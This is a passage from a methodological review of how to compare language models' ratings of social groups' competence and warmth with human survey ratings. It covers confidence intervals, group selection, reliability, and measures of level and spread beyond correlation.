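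## How much a correlation across a few groups can show

The sample size of a correlation across groups is the number of groups. In Ostrow's competence data, each human mean is based on answers from up to 97 people, and each GPT-3.5 mean on more than a hundred ratings. More people or more runs would make the means more precise, but GPT-3.5's rho, 0.79 here, would still be computed from seven pairs of means.

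Those seven pairs are not entirely independent evidence because, as Ostrow and Lopez point out, the groups overlap. Gay men are men, and someone can be both nonbinary and bisexual. If a model's rating of one group is inaccurate, its rating of another may therefore be inaccurate for the same reason.

### Significance tests and confidence intervals

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. Seven groups can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and if GPT-3.5's ratings were unrelated to people's, each order would be equally likely. Of these, 121 have a rho of 0.79 or more with the human order, and another 121 have a rho of -0.79 or less. Together they make up 4.8%, so GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.79 only just passes the usual two-sided 5% threshold. The next lower possible rho, 0.75, would fail, at 6.6%.

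Passing this test makes a purely random order implausible, but a model that only loosely follows the human order could also pass.

A confidence interval shows which strengths of relationship are compatible with the data. The standard method uses the Fisher transformation. For n groups, the 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) \pm \frac{1.96\,c}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and -1, where a coefficient has little room to vary, so the margin of error is about the same across the scale. GPT-3.5's rho becomes 1.06 on the stretched scale. If the constant c is 1, its value for Pearson's r, the margin is 0.98 either way. Converting back to the original scale gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.97.

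Rho varies somewhat more from sample to sample than r does, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, give a larger constant for it, the square root of 1 + ρ²/2. With this constant, GPT-3.5's interval widens to between -0.06 and 0.97, which includes zero even though the permutation test was just significant. The two methods rest on different assumptions, and the Fisher formula is only a rough approximation with seven groups. A result this close to the significance threshold is not strong evidence either way.

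The table gives the results for all three models using the larger constant. LLaMA 2's permutation result is a range because it depends on how the tie between men and heterosexual people is broken.

| Model | Spearman's rho | Approximate 95% interval | Random orders at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | -0.06 to 0.97 | 4.8% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.70 | -0.22 to 0.96 | 9 to 11% |

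In this table, Gemini's correlation with human ratings is significant and LLaMA 2's is not, but that is not evidence that the two models differ in how well they match people. Most of Gemini's interval lies inside LLaMA 2's much wider one.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally good, because the researcher compares them all with the same human means. If a sample of people happens to rate women unusually low, every model's coefficient will change. Deutsch and colleagues recommend testing the difference between two models directly, with a permutation test that randomly swaps their scores.

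A simple test for GPT-3.5 and Gemini swaps the two models' ranks for some of the groups, re-ranks each list and recalculates both correlations with the human ranking. The models give men and heterosexual people the same ranks, so swaps matter only for the other five groups, which gives 32 combinations. In 6 of the 32 (19%), the list that started as Gemini's has the higher correlation by at least 0.18, the observed gap. A gap this large would therefore not be unusual even if neither model were really closer to people than the other.

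More groups would narrow the interval considerably. For the same rho of 0.79, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.92 with 23 groups, the number in the first study by Fiske and colleagues, and from about 0.68 to 0.86 with 100, roughly the number in *STEREOMAP*. If the correlation is moderate, the interval can still be wide with about fifty items. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a paper on automatic measures of how well software finds disinformation narratives, reports an interval of 0.26 to 0.72 for one rho based on about that many data points.

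Very high coefficients have narrower intervals. *FindLink* (2026) compares a model's scores for 12 AI systems with human scores and reports an r of 0.958, with an interval from 0.854 to 0.989.

Some researchers get far larger samples by collecting ratings of associations instead of groups. *StereoTales* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations are, and finds a rho of 0.62. The Fisher formula would give an interval of only 0.59 to 0.65, but it assumes that the associations are independent. Ratings of associations that involve the same attribute may well vary together, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

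### The choice of groups

The correlation between GPT-3.5's competence ratings and people's depends on which groups are included. GPT-3.5 ranks only women out of place. Without them, the other six groups are in the same order as in the human ratings, and rho is 1.0. With women included but without men and heterosexual people, the two groups that both people and the model rate highest, rho is 0.4. Pearson's r also falls, from 0.93 to 0.64.

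Adding groups can raise the coefficient just as easily. Suppose the survey had also covered doctors and homeless people, and both the human raters and GPT-3.5 had ranked doctors first and homeless people last. The model would still rank women three places too high among the original seven groups, but rho would rise from 0.79 to 0.90.

| Groups included | Number of groups | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
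| Lesbians, gay men, bisexual people, women, nonbinary people | 5 | 0.40 |
| The same, with men and heterosexual people | 7 | 0.79 |
| The same, with doctors and homeless people (hypothetical) | 9 | 0.90 |

Groups at the extremes raise the correlation because they are easy to rank. Almost any model that has learned something about social status will rate doctors as the most competent group in the survey and homeless people as the least competent. Each extreme group adds pairs that the model orders correctly, so its errors among the middle groups lower the correlation less.

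A more drastic example comes from machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) exam​ines metrics, which are programs that score translations, by correlating their scores for translation systems with human scores. Across 22 English-to-German systems, a metric called YiSi-2 had an r of 0.92. When two systems with extreme human scores were removed, r fell to -0.01. The metric had given a very bad system a low score, but its scores for the remaining 20 systems had almost no linear relationship with the human ones.

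Correlations can also be unreliable when the selected items are close together. Mathur and colleagues took German-to-English systems four at a time, in order of quality. Two metrics had a correlation of 1 with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but -1 on the top four. The systems in such a small set may be so similar that their human order is partly chance. The same problem applies to the correlation of 0.4 for GPT-3.5, because the human means of the five remaining groups span 0.86 of a point, about half the 1.68 points that all seven span.

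Dropping women from the analysis as an outlier would be a mistake. Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, because an item on which the human and automatic scores disagree may be the error the researcher needs to find. They compare each score's distance from the median with the typical distance. By this rule, none of the seven groups is an outlier on competence, not even men. A researcher can still report how the coefficient changes when each group is left out in turn. For GPT-3.5, it ranges from 0.66 to 1.0.

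The best choice of groups depends on the question. A wide range of groups is suitable for checking that a rating task works at all. If the question is how a model ranks women or sexual minorities relative to one another, adding doctors and homeless people makes the coefficient less informative.

### Noise in the ratings

Even a model whose means exactly matched those of the whole population would not correlate perfectly with a survey, because the survey's means contain random error. Reliability is how consistent a set of group means would be if the researcher repeated the measurement with new people. It ranges from 0, if the differences between the means are all random error, to 1, if the means contain no random error.

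The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom rho is named, worked out how much noise lowers a correlation. If the errors in the two sets of means are independent, then

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{human}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{model}}}}$$

Spearman's correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the human means have a reliability of 0.80, the model's have 0.95 and the observed correlation is 0.70, the corrected value is 0.80. The denominator, here 0.87, is also the highest correlation a researcher could expect to observe if the underlying means agreed perfectly. Researchers call it the noise ceiling. The formula is for Pearson's r and holds only approximately for rank correlations.

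One way to estimate human reliability is to split the raters into two halves at random, calculate each group's mean in both halves, and correlate the two sets of means. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) did this for ratings of images by 25 people, and repeated the split 20 times because a single split can give a high correlation by chance. The correlation between halves, r, understates the reliability of the full set because each half has fewer raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts for this.

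In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the two halves of the ratings correlated at only 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings. The square root of 0.525 is 0.72, close to the paper's ceiling of 0.74 for a model's correlation with the ratings. The model's observed correlation was 0.262, or about 0.36 after correction. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains part of the weak agreement, but most of the shortfall remains.

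Researchers sometimes use the correlation between two individual raters as the ceiling instead. This ceiling is too low because both raters' scores are noisy, while a good model predicts a less noisy average. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows this for essay marks. In the street study, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.14, so two people's ratings would correlate at roughly that level. A perfect model would correlate with one person's ratings at 0.37, the square root of 0.14, and with the average of many people's ratings at a much higher value.

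If a researcher has each group's mean, number of ratings and standard deviation, there is no need to split the raters. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the ceiling for a perfect predictor from these figures:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the group means} - \text{average error variance}}{\text{variance of the group means}}}$$

The error variance of a group's mean is the variance of its individual ratings divided by the number of ratings. Cumlin checked the formula on four sets of ratings of speech, films and music. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar surveys. On one set of speech clips, the two figures were 0.798 and 0.801.

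The human competence means in Ostrow's survey have a variance of 0.35 across the seven groups. If individual ratings of a group had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the error variance with 97 people would be about 0.01 and the ceiling 0.99. Without men and heterosexual people, the variance across the remaining five groups is only 0.11, and the ceiling would be 0.95. Rater noise is therefore a small problem compared with having so few groups. Both ceilings are rough, because Cumlin advises using the formula with at least 50 items.

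Reliability is harder to define for a model, because the estimate looks close to 1 if a researcher only repeats one prompt and lower if the wording varies too. Correcting for unreliability removes only the kind of noise that the repeated measurements contain. It cannot make up for a small number of groups, and it can produce impossible values. For example, dividing an observed correlation of 0.93 by a ceiling of 0.90 gives a corrected correlation of 1.03.

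### Correlations between averages and between individuals

The status and competence ratings from Fiske and colleagues correlated more strongly across group means than within individual students' answers. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed the same general problem in data from the 1930 United States census. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 among individuals and 0.95 across the percentages for nine regions. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.12 among individuals but -0.62 across regions, because immigrants tended to live in regions where more people could read. Robinson called correlations between group figures ecological and warned against reading them as facts about individuals.

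A small calculation shows how much averaging ratings can affect a correlation by itself. Suppose the groups' true mean competence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, about the same as in Ostrow's survey, and individuals' ratings vary around each group's mean with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a model's ratings equal the true means exactly.

| People averaged for each group | Expected correlation with the model |
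|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 97 | 0.99 |

The model is the same in every row. The correlation rises because averaging cancels out differences between people but keeps the differences between groups. The number of people needed for a reliable average depends on how much they disagree. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which uses human ratings to assess measures of meaning, a reliability of 0.90 would require about 14 raters per item when people saw the items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they saw them in context.

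Averaging within groups raises a correlation only if the groups really differ. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares the time people took over content-moderation decisions with the amount of text models produced while reasoning about them. When the researchers averaged the decisions within random groups, the correlation stayed near its original value, between 0.14 and 0.19, because random grouping averages away the real differences along with the noise. A high correlation across social groups therefore requires real differences between the groups that also appear in the model's ratings, so it is not just an artefact of averaging.

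Correlations with average ratings are still poor evidence about individuals. A model's ratings can easily correlate with the average more closely than most people's do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated more closely with the mean of the other participants' ratings than 29 of 36 individual participants' ratings did. Averaging several people's ratings raised the correlation with the mean substantially, while averaging several GPT-5 runs raised it only a little. A fair comparison for averaged model ratings is therefore an average of several people's ratings, not a typical person's.

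Calling what averaging removes "noise" can also mislead, because much of it is real disagreement. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied models that predict individuals' survey answers from descriptions of them. Across 133 questions, GPT-4.1's average predictions correlated with the average human answers at 0.77, but its predictions explained only 4.4% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average. In a second dataset, where the same people answered the same questions twice, 61% of that variance was stable over about four weeks, and most of the variance the model missed there came from these stable differences.

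### Resampling groups, raters and prompts

The Fisher interval treats the group means as data points and ignores the ratings behind them. Bootstrapping can account for those ratings. The researcher draws a new sample from the original data at random, with replacement, so some items may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

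The width of the interval depends on what the researcher resamples. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the associations that models and people have with abstract words, and gives each model's correlation a plus-or-minus value based on resampling its ten runs. That value covers random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of words or from the people who supplied the human data. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), intervals widened when the researchers also resampled the reference texts their metrics used for comparison.

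Deutsch and colleagues tested which kind of resampling gives accurate confidence intervals. Their data covered summarization programs and the documents those programs summarized. They randomly split both into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Over many repetitions, the interval should contain that correlation about 95% of the time. The table gives the range of the actual percentages across three datasets, for correlations between the programs' average scores.

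| What the researchers resampled | Intervals containing the new correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 58 to 70% |
| Programs only | 76 to 81% |
| Both | 82 to 98% |
| Nothing (Fisher interval) | 72 to 87% |

Resampling both worked best, but the intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, a common metric that counts the word pairs shared by two texts, the interval for Kendall's tau on one dataset of 16 programs ran from -0.09 to 0.84. The metric might therefore put 9 to 54% of program pairs in the wrong order.

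For stereotype ratings, the social groups correspond to the programs, and the raters and prompts correspond to the documents. A full bootstrap would draw groups, raters and prompt wordings at random, recalculate each group's human and model means from the drawn ratings, and then recalculate rho. Each person's ratings should be kept together, because someone who gives high numbers to one group tends to give them to others. The same applies to the ratings from each prompt wording.

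Even this method is crude with only seven groups. A random draw of seven, with replacement, contains fewer than five different groups on average and leaves out any particular group 34% of the time. For GPT-3.5's competence ratings, every draw without women gives a rho of 1, because women are the only misplaced group. The upper end of the interval is therefore always 1.0, which is little evidence of how well the model would do on other groups.

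Whether to resample groups depends on the claim. Ostrow and Lopez chose their seven groups deliberately, and a researcher who wants to know only how models rank those seven can keep them fixed and resample raters and prompts. The order is still somewhat uncertain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, each human mean has a standard error of about 0.1, and the means for lesbians, gay men and bisexual people are only about 0.15 apart, so another 97 people might well put these three groups in a different order. A claim that a model shares human stereotypes in general also covers groups that nobody in the study rated, so its interval has to include the uncertainty from the choice of groups.

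## Why the order can agree while the levels differ

More groups and more raters make a correlation more precise, but they do not make it sensitive to the level of the ratings. A model could give every group a mean between 4.90 and 4.96 and still have a rank correlation of 1 with human ratings, as long as its means followed the human order.

### What the coefficients leave out

A function f preserves order if f(a) is greater than f(b) whenever a is greater than b. Examples are adding half a point, doubling and, for positive numbers, squaring. If a researcher applies such a function to all of a model's group means, every group keeps its rank. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of the groups, so neither changes.

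Pearson's r ignores a narrower set of changes. Replace each model mean y with a + by, where b is positive. The average becomes a + bȳ, so each group's distance from the average becomes b times what it was, and

$$r' = \frac{b\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{b\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}} = r$$

The shift a has disappeared and the stretch b cancels. Squaring the means can change r, because it widens the gaps at the top of the scale more than those at the bottom.

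Both proofs are about group means. A change to the individual ratings can reorder the means even if it never reverses the order of any two ratings. Suppose one group gets ratings of 1, 5 and 5, for a mean of 3.67, and another gets 3, 3 and 4, for a mean of 3.33. If a model gives a 4 wherever people would give a 5, the first group's mean falls to 3.00, below the second group's. A pattern such as avoiding the top of the scale can therefore lower a rank correlation if some groups get more varied ratings than others.

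### Measures of level and spread

A correlation is still worth calculating, but a researcher who cares about level also needs another measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical text, found a median correlation of 0.69 between models' and experts' scores in 13 studies, and advises readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately.

The simplest measure is the mean difference, which is the average of the model's group means minus the average of the human group means. For GPT-3.5's competence ratings in Ostrow's thesis, it is 3.29 minus 3.07, or +0.22. The mean difference can be near zero even when the errors for individual groups are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

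A regression line predicts the model's mean for a group from the human mean. For GPT-3.5 the line is

$$\text{model mean} = 1.37 + 0.62 \times \text{human mean}$$

The slope of 0.62 means that if people rate two groups one point apart, the line predicts that GPT-3.5 will rate them 0.62 apart. The intercept of 1.37 is the predicted GPT-3.5 rating for a human mean of zero, which is off the scale, so it doesn't measure the difference in levels. The line predicts equal ratings at a human mean of about 3.64. It predicts that GPT-3.5 will rate groups below that point higher than people do, and groups above it lower.

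A slope below 1 can result from a weak correlation as well as from a model's group means being closer together than people's. The slope equals r multiplied by the model's spread and divided by the human spread. GPT-3.5's r is 0.93 and its spread is 0.67 times the human spread, so its slope is below 1 almost entirely because of the smaller spread.

The root mean squared difference gives the typical size of the error in scale points. It is the square root of the average squared difference across groups. For GPT-3.5 it is 0.33.

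Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, puts level, spread and correlation into one number. With s for the standard deviation of each set of means,

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

The coefficient reaches 1 only if every model mean equals the corresponding human mean. It equals r if the two sets of means have the same average and spread, and is closer to zero otherwise. GPT-3.5's coefficient is 0.78, compared with an r of 0.93. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is a similar measure and equals 0.81 for these data. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied it to average human scores and models' scores, and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. A rank correlation would not have reflected any difference between grading scales that affected only the level of the scores.

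Lin's coefficient still depends on which groups a study includes, because the same error lowers it less when the groups' ratings are more spread out. The root mean squared difference does not have this weakness, but someone has to judge how many scale points matter.

A Bland-Altman plot shows the difference between the model and human means for each group. Each point is a group. The horizontal axis shows the average of the group's two means, and the vertical axis shows the model mean minus the human mean. Lines mark the mean difference and the limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the mean difference. For GPT-3.5, the limits are -0.30 and 0.73. If the differences were normally distributed and did not depend on the level of the ratings, about 95% of them would fall between the limits.

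The horizontal axis uses the average of the human and model means because using the human mean alone can create a misleading trend. If people rate a group too low by chance, its human mean is low and its difference is high, which produces a downward trend even if the model has no such tendency. Averaging the two means reduces this problem.

### Shift, spread and pattern

The mean squared difference splits exactly into three parts. The average of a set of squared differences equals the square of their mean plus their variance. The variance of the differences is s_x² + s_y² − 2r·s_x·s_y, which rearranges to give the last two terms below:

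$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_i - x_i)^2 = (\bar{y} - \bar{x})^2 + (s_y - s_x)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - r)$$

The shift term is the squared level difference. The spread term is zero if the two sets of means are equally spread out. The pattern term is zero only if r is 1, and it is the only one of the three in which r appears. (The standard deviations here divide by n rather than n − 1, or the parts would not add up exactly.)

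Psychologists have drawn this distinction since at least 1953, when Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser wrote about how to compare two people's profiles of test scores. They called a profile's average its elevation and the variation around that average its scatter. Shape was their term for what remained after equalizing both. In a study of stereotype ratings, each profile is a list of group means, and a correlation between two profiles compares only their shapes.

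For GPT-3.5's competence ratings, the mean squared difference is 0.106, of which 0.047 is shift, 0.033 is spread and 0.026 is pattern. About three-quarters of the disagreement with people therefore comes from shift and spread, which do not affect r. The table, calculated from the figures in Ostrow's appendix, adds the other two models.

| Competence, seven groups | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | LLaMA 2 |
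|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Regression slope | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Model spread ÷ human spread | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Root mean squared difference | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share of squared difference: shift | 44% | 20% | 18% |
| Share: spread | 31% | 47% | 68% |
| Share: pattern | 25% | 33% | 14% |

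LLaMA 2 has nearly the same r as the others but a much lower concordance coefficient. Its group means span only about half a point, less than a third of the human range. The correlation doesn't show the largest difference between LLaMA 2 and people, which is that LLaMA 2 gives the groups similar ratings.

### Which groups rise

Ostrow and Lopez describe the models' ratings as shifted towards the positive end, but a uniform shift describes the competence ratings poorly. The groups below are ordered by their human ratings, from lowest to highest.

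| Group | Human mean | GPT-3.5 minus human |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 2.27 | +0.57 |
| Women | 2.62 | +0.61 |
| Bisexual people | 2.82 | +0.16 |
| Gay men | 2.98 | +0.12 |
| Lesbians | 3.13 | +0.06 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.72 | +0.04 |
| Men | 3.95 | -0.05 |

The two lowest-rated groups rise by about 0.6, the other five by an average of 0.07, and men fall slightly. The trend also appears on a Bland-Altman plot, where the correlation between the differences and the averages is -0.76, so chance errors in the human means do not fully explain it. Because of the trend, the limits of agreement are too wide for the groups people rate highly.

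As a result, the gap between men and women falls from 1.33 points in human ratings to 0.67 in GPT-3.5's and 0.31 in LLaMA 2's. A uniform shift would have left the gap unchanged. Whether a smaller gap counts as less stereotyping depends on what the ratings are for, but a researcher estimating how large a difference society perceives between men and women would get the wrong answer from either model.

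Levels also matter when a researcher interprets the midpoint of the scale. People rate four of the seven groups below 3 on competence, while GPT-3.5 rates only two below 3. The mean difference between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's is larger on warmth (+0.54). People rate nonbinary people 2.60 and lesbians 2.64 on warmth, while GPT-3.5 rates them 3.51 and 3.46. People's answers thus indicate that society sees both groups as somewhat cold, while GPT-3.5's indicate that society sees them as somewhat warm.

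Models can agree closely with people about each of two groups and still disagree about the gap between them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) collected ratings of Standard Dutch and of Straattaal, an urban youth variety. Within each variety, correlations between models' and people's mean ratings ranged from 0.37 to 0.94. For the difference between the two varieties' ratings, they ranged from -0.54 to 0.71. Models and people share a tendency to rate some attributes higher than others, which raises the correlations within each variety but cancels out when one variety's ratings are subtracted from the other's.

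### StereoTales: many associations, a small shift

Seven groups and three old models are a narrow basis for any general claim about levels. *StereoTales* provides a much larger comparison with recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its people and models rated how harmful an association is, such as the one between Jewish people and financial professions, not the groups themselves. The 1,580 associations came from stories the models had written.

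The human raters were 247 people in the United Kingdom, about 90% of them White. Each person rated 50 associations on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype. Each association got 7.9 ratings on average. Each of the 23 models answered the same question three times per association.

The ratings averaged across models correlated with the human averages (r = 0.64, rho = 0.62). On average, the models rated the associations slightly less harmful than people did, by about 0.11 of a point. The models' averages were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.76 compared with 0.59 for people.

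From these figures, shift accounts for about 3% of the squared difference, spread for 8% and pattern for 89%, a very different split from the one for GPT-3.5's competence ratings. Here the correlation reflects most of the disagreement. Part of the pattern term is noise, because about eight people rated each association and they often disagreed. By a rough calculation, removing the noise on both sides would raise r to about 0.8.

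The models' average ratings were more spread out than people's, even though the models used the top of the scale less. Only 1.7% of the models' ratings were a 5, compared with 5.2% of people's, while both groups gave a 1 about 14% of the time. The averages probably spread more widely because the models agreed with one another more. For a typical association, the standard deviation was 0.61 between models' ratings and 1.00 between people's. Disagreement can pull an average toward the middle of the scale. If half of the raters answer 2 and half answer 5, the average is 3.5, whereas if nearly all of them answer 4, it stays close to 4.

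The models differ greatly in ways the combined figures don't show. Ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4o correlate almost equally well with human ratings (r = 0.59 and 0.58), but their regression lines are far apart.

| Model | Intercept | Slope | Predicted rating if people average 2 | Predicted rating if people average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | -0.68 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 3.35 |
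| GPT-4o | 1.38 | 0.60 | 2.57 | 3.76 |

For an association that people find fairly harmless, the two predictions differ by more than a point. A company that flagged ratings of 3 or more would get very different numbers of flags depending on which model it used, and it would have no reason to expect this from the correlations.

The errors also depended on the subject. Models underrated harm by 0.13 to 0.31 points for associations involving age, marital status, political orientation, education, urban or rural residence, employment, income, religion and immigration status. They overrated it by 0.12 points for gender and 0.15 for gender alignment.

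To check whether these errors came from some models being harsher than others, the researchers centred the ratings by subtracting each model's average from its own ratings and the human average from the human ratings. This removed much of the variation between model families, such as the leniency of Google's models, but the differences between subjects remained. Correcting for level would therefore not make the models' judgements match people's. Some of the remaining error could still come from how widely each model spreads its ratings, which centring does not change.

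### Personal profiles: no shift, more contrast

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* found that people and models gave almost the same average rating, but the spread of their ratings differed. In the part of the study with human participants, 198 people and 14 models used five statements on a 7-point scale to rate six written profiles of employees. Two profiles were designed to be socially attractive, two mixed and two unattractive. About half of the participants saw the profiles with the genders swapped, and the means below come from the swapped version.

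| Type of profile | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 |
| Average | 4.22 | 4.21 |

People rated the attractive profiles 2.78 points higher than the unattractive ones, while the models rated them 4.01 points higher. The mean difference between models and people is practically zero, and the correlations are high (r = 0.98, rho = 0.94), so neither measure shows the models' stronger contrast. With the original genders, r was also 0.98, rho was 0.89, and the models again rated the attractive profiles higher and the unattractive ones lower than people did.

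Models can differ from one another in the same way. When 34 models rated a longer set of 12 profiles, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.95. Yet their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, and the standard deviation of a model's ratings ranged from 1.10 to 2.41.

These profiles described how each person behaves and included clear signs of warmth or aggression. A bare group name such as "lesbians" gives a model much less information. The study is good evidence that models and people can agree on order while using the rating scale differently, but weak evidence about whether models will rate social groups higher or lower than people do.

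### What might cause the differences

Developers train chatbots to avoid offensive statements, which could raise the chatbots' ratings of groups that society views negatively. The most relevant evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, in which Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models to list 50 characteristics for each of 87 social categories. They scored how favourable the answers were, with zero as neutral. The two models tuned as assistants gave favourable characteristics on average (0.19 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.26 for Mixtral). The base version of Llama 3, which had no such tuning, gave neutral ones (-0.03).

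This fits the explanation but does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than their tuning. A proper test would compare a base model with its tuned version.

The ratings of the seven groups only partly fit the idea that training mainly protected minorities. If it had, GPT-3.5's competence ratings of lesbians, gay men and bisexual people should have risen clearly too, but they rose by 0.16 at most. On warmth, one of the largest rises was for men (+0.81), whom safety training has little obvious reason to protect.

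The list of traits could also cause the difference in levels. If all the traits are favourable, a tendency to agree raises every group's ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to agree both with statements about themselves and with the opposite statements, by up to 1.5 scale points.

Nobody has tested this on the seven groups. But a general tendency to give high numbers should raise all groups by similar amounts on both dimensions, and GPT-3.5's ratings rose more than twice as much on warmth as on competence. Nicolas and Caliskan found a similar imbalance in the same model without using a list of favourable traits. The characteristics it gave were clearly higher than people's on sociability, morality and ability, but no higher on assertiveness. The list of traits therefore can't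 be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect.

There is better experimental evidence for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, but it comes from a different task. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction consistently produced a large shift towards desirable answers. The shift was much smaller when the models had to say which of two equally desirable statements fitted better.

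The experiment shows that models can make themselves look good on a rating scale when told to, and that a different format limits this. It does not measure how much they do so without being told. The *LLM-Native* paper cites a 2024 result in which models' self-descriptions moved by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards desirable answers as they answered more questions. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* describes similar evidence from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with a stronger effect in more recent models. All of this evidence concerns how a model describes itself or a character. A societal-view question asks how other people see a group, so a low rating need not make the respondent look bad, although a model may still avoid giving one.

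Models may also avoid the ends of the scale. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found that simulated respondents almost never chose the lowest category in a questionnaire about using computers and mobile devices. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes left that category at 0.2 to 0.3% of answers, and reversing the order of the categories left it at 0.3 to 0.4%, so neither the instruction nor the order was the main cause. Even when a description said that the person had not used the internet in the past month, only 17% of the simulated answers about computers were in the lowest category, compared with 78% among real people in that position. Most of the simulated answers were one category higher.

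Avoiding only the lowest category would raise the lowest-rated groups most, as in GPT-3.5's competence ratings. Avoiding both ends equally would pull groups towards the midpoint of 3, but GPT-3.5's regression line predicts no change at 3.64. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) finds signs that two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model, prefer the middle of the scale when answering questions about values. Ostrow's group means can't show whether a model avoided the end categories, because the same mean can come from many 3s or from a mixture of 1s and 5s. Testing this would require the distribution of individual ratings.

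A narrow range of individual answers doesn't determine how far apart the group means are. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which gave work questionnaires to simulated employees, the median model's answers to a question varied only about half as much as people's, despite an instruction not to give socially desirable answers. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) also found much less variation between simulated respondents than between people, but the models' averages were lower than people's on questions people rated low and higher on questions people rated high. This matches *StereoTales* and the social-attraction study, but is the reverse of the seven-group data.

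A study could separate these causes by having the base and tuned versions of a model rate the same groups on favourable traits and their opposites, and by publishing every individual rating. Okada and colleagues' paired format would suit this purpose less well than the rating scale. If a model only picks whether "warm" or "competent" fits women better, its answers show the balance between the two traits for women, but not whether it rates women above or below men on either.

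## Correlations reported between models and people

Published correlations between models and people range from below zero to above 0.9, but few are calculated across social groups. Some are calculated across traits within a group, and others across tweets or the attributes of a language variety, so readers need to know which items the researchers ranked before comparing two coefficients. Jeoung and colleagues calculated no correlation between models and people.

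### Studies from 2022 to 2024

Cao and colleagues ranked combinations of a group and a trait. Their human ratings cover 25 groups, such as women, immigrants and Mormons, on sixteen pairs of opposite traits, such as cold and warm. Participants rated each pair on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded answers from the 114 of 247 participants who failed attention and consistency checks, and kept 20 sets of ratings for each group.

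The sensitivity test, devised for BERT and RoBERTa, starts from a template such as "That [group] is [trait]". It calculates the smallest change to the model's last layer that would make the trait the most probable word. If a small change is enough, the model strongly associates the group with the trait.

On this measure, RoBERTa's scores had an overall Kendall's tau of 0.199 with the human ratings, and BERT's had 0.116. Cao and colleagues call RoBERTa's agreement moderate, on a scale where moderate starts at 0.20. But they had picked the templates that best matched human ratings of four of the groups. Without those four groups, RoBERTa's tau is 0.174, which is weak on the same scale.

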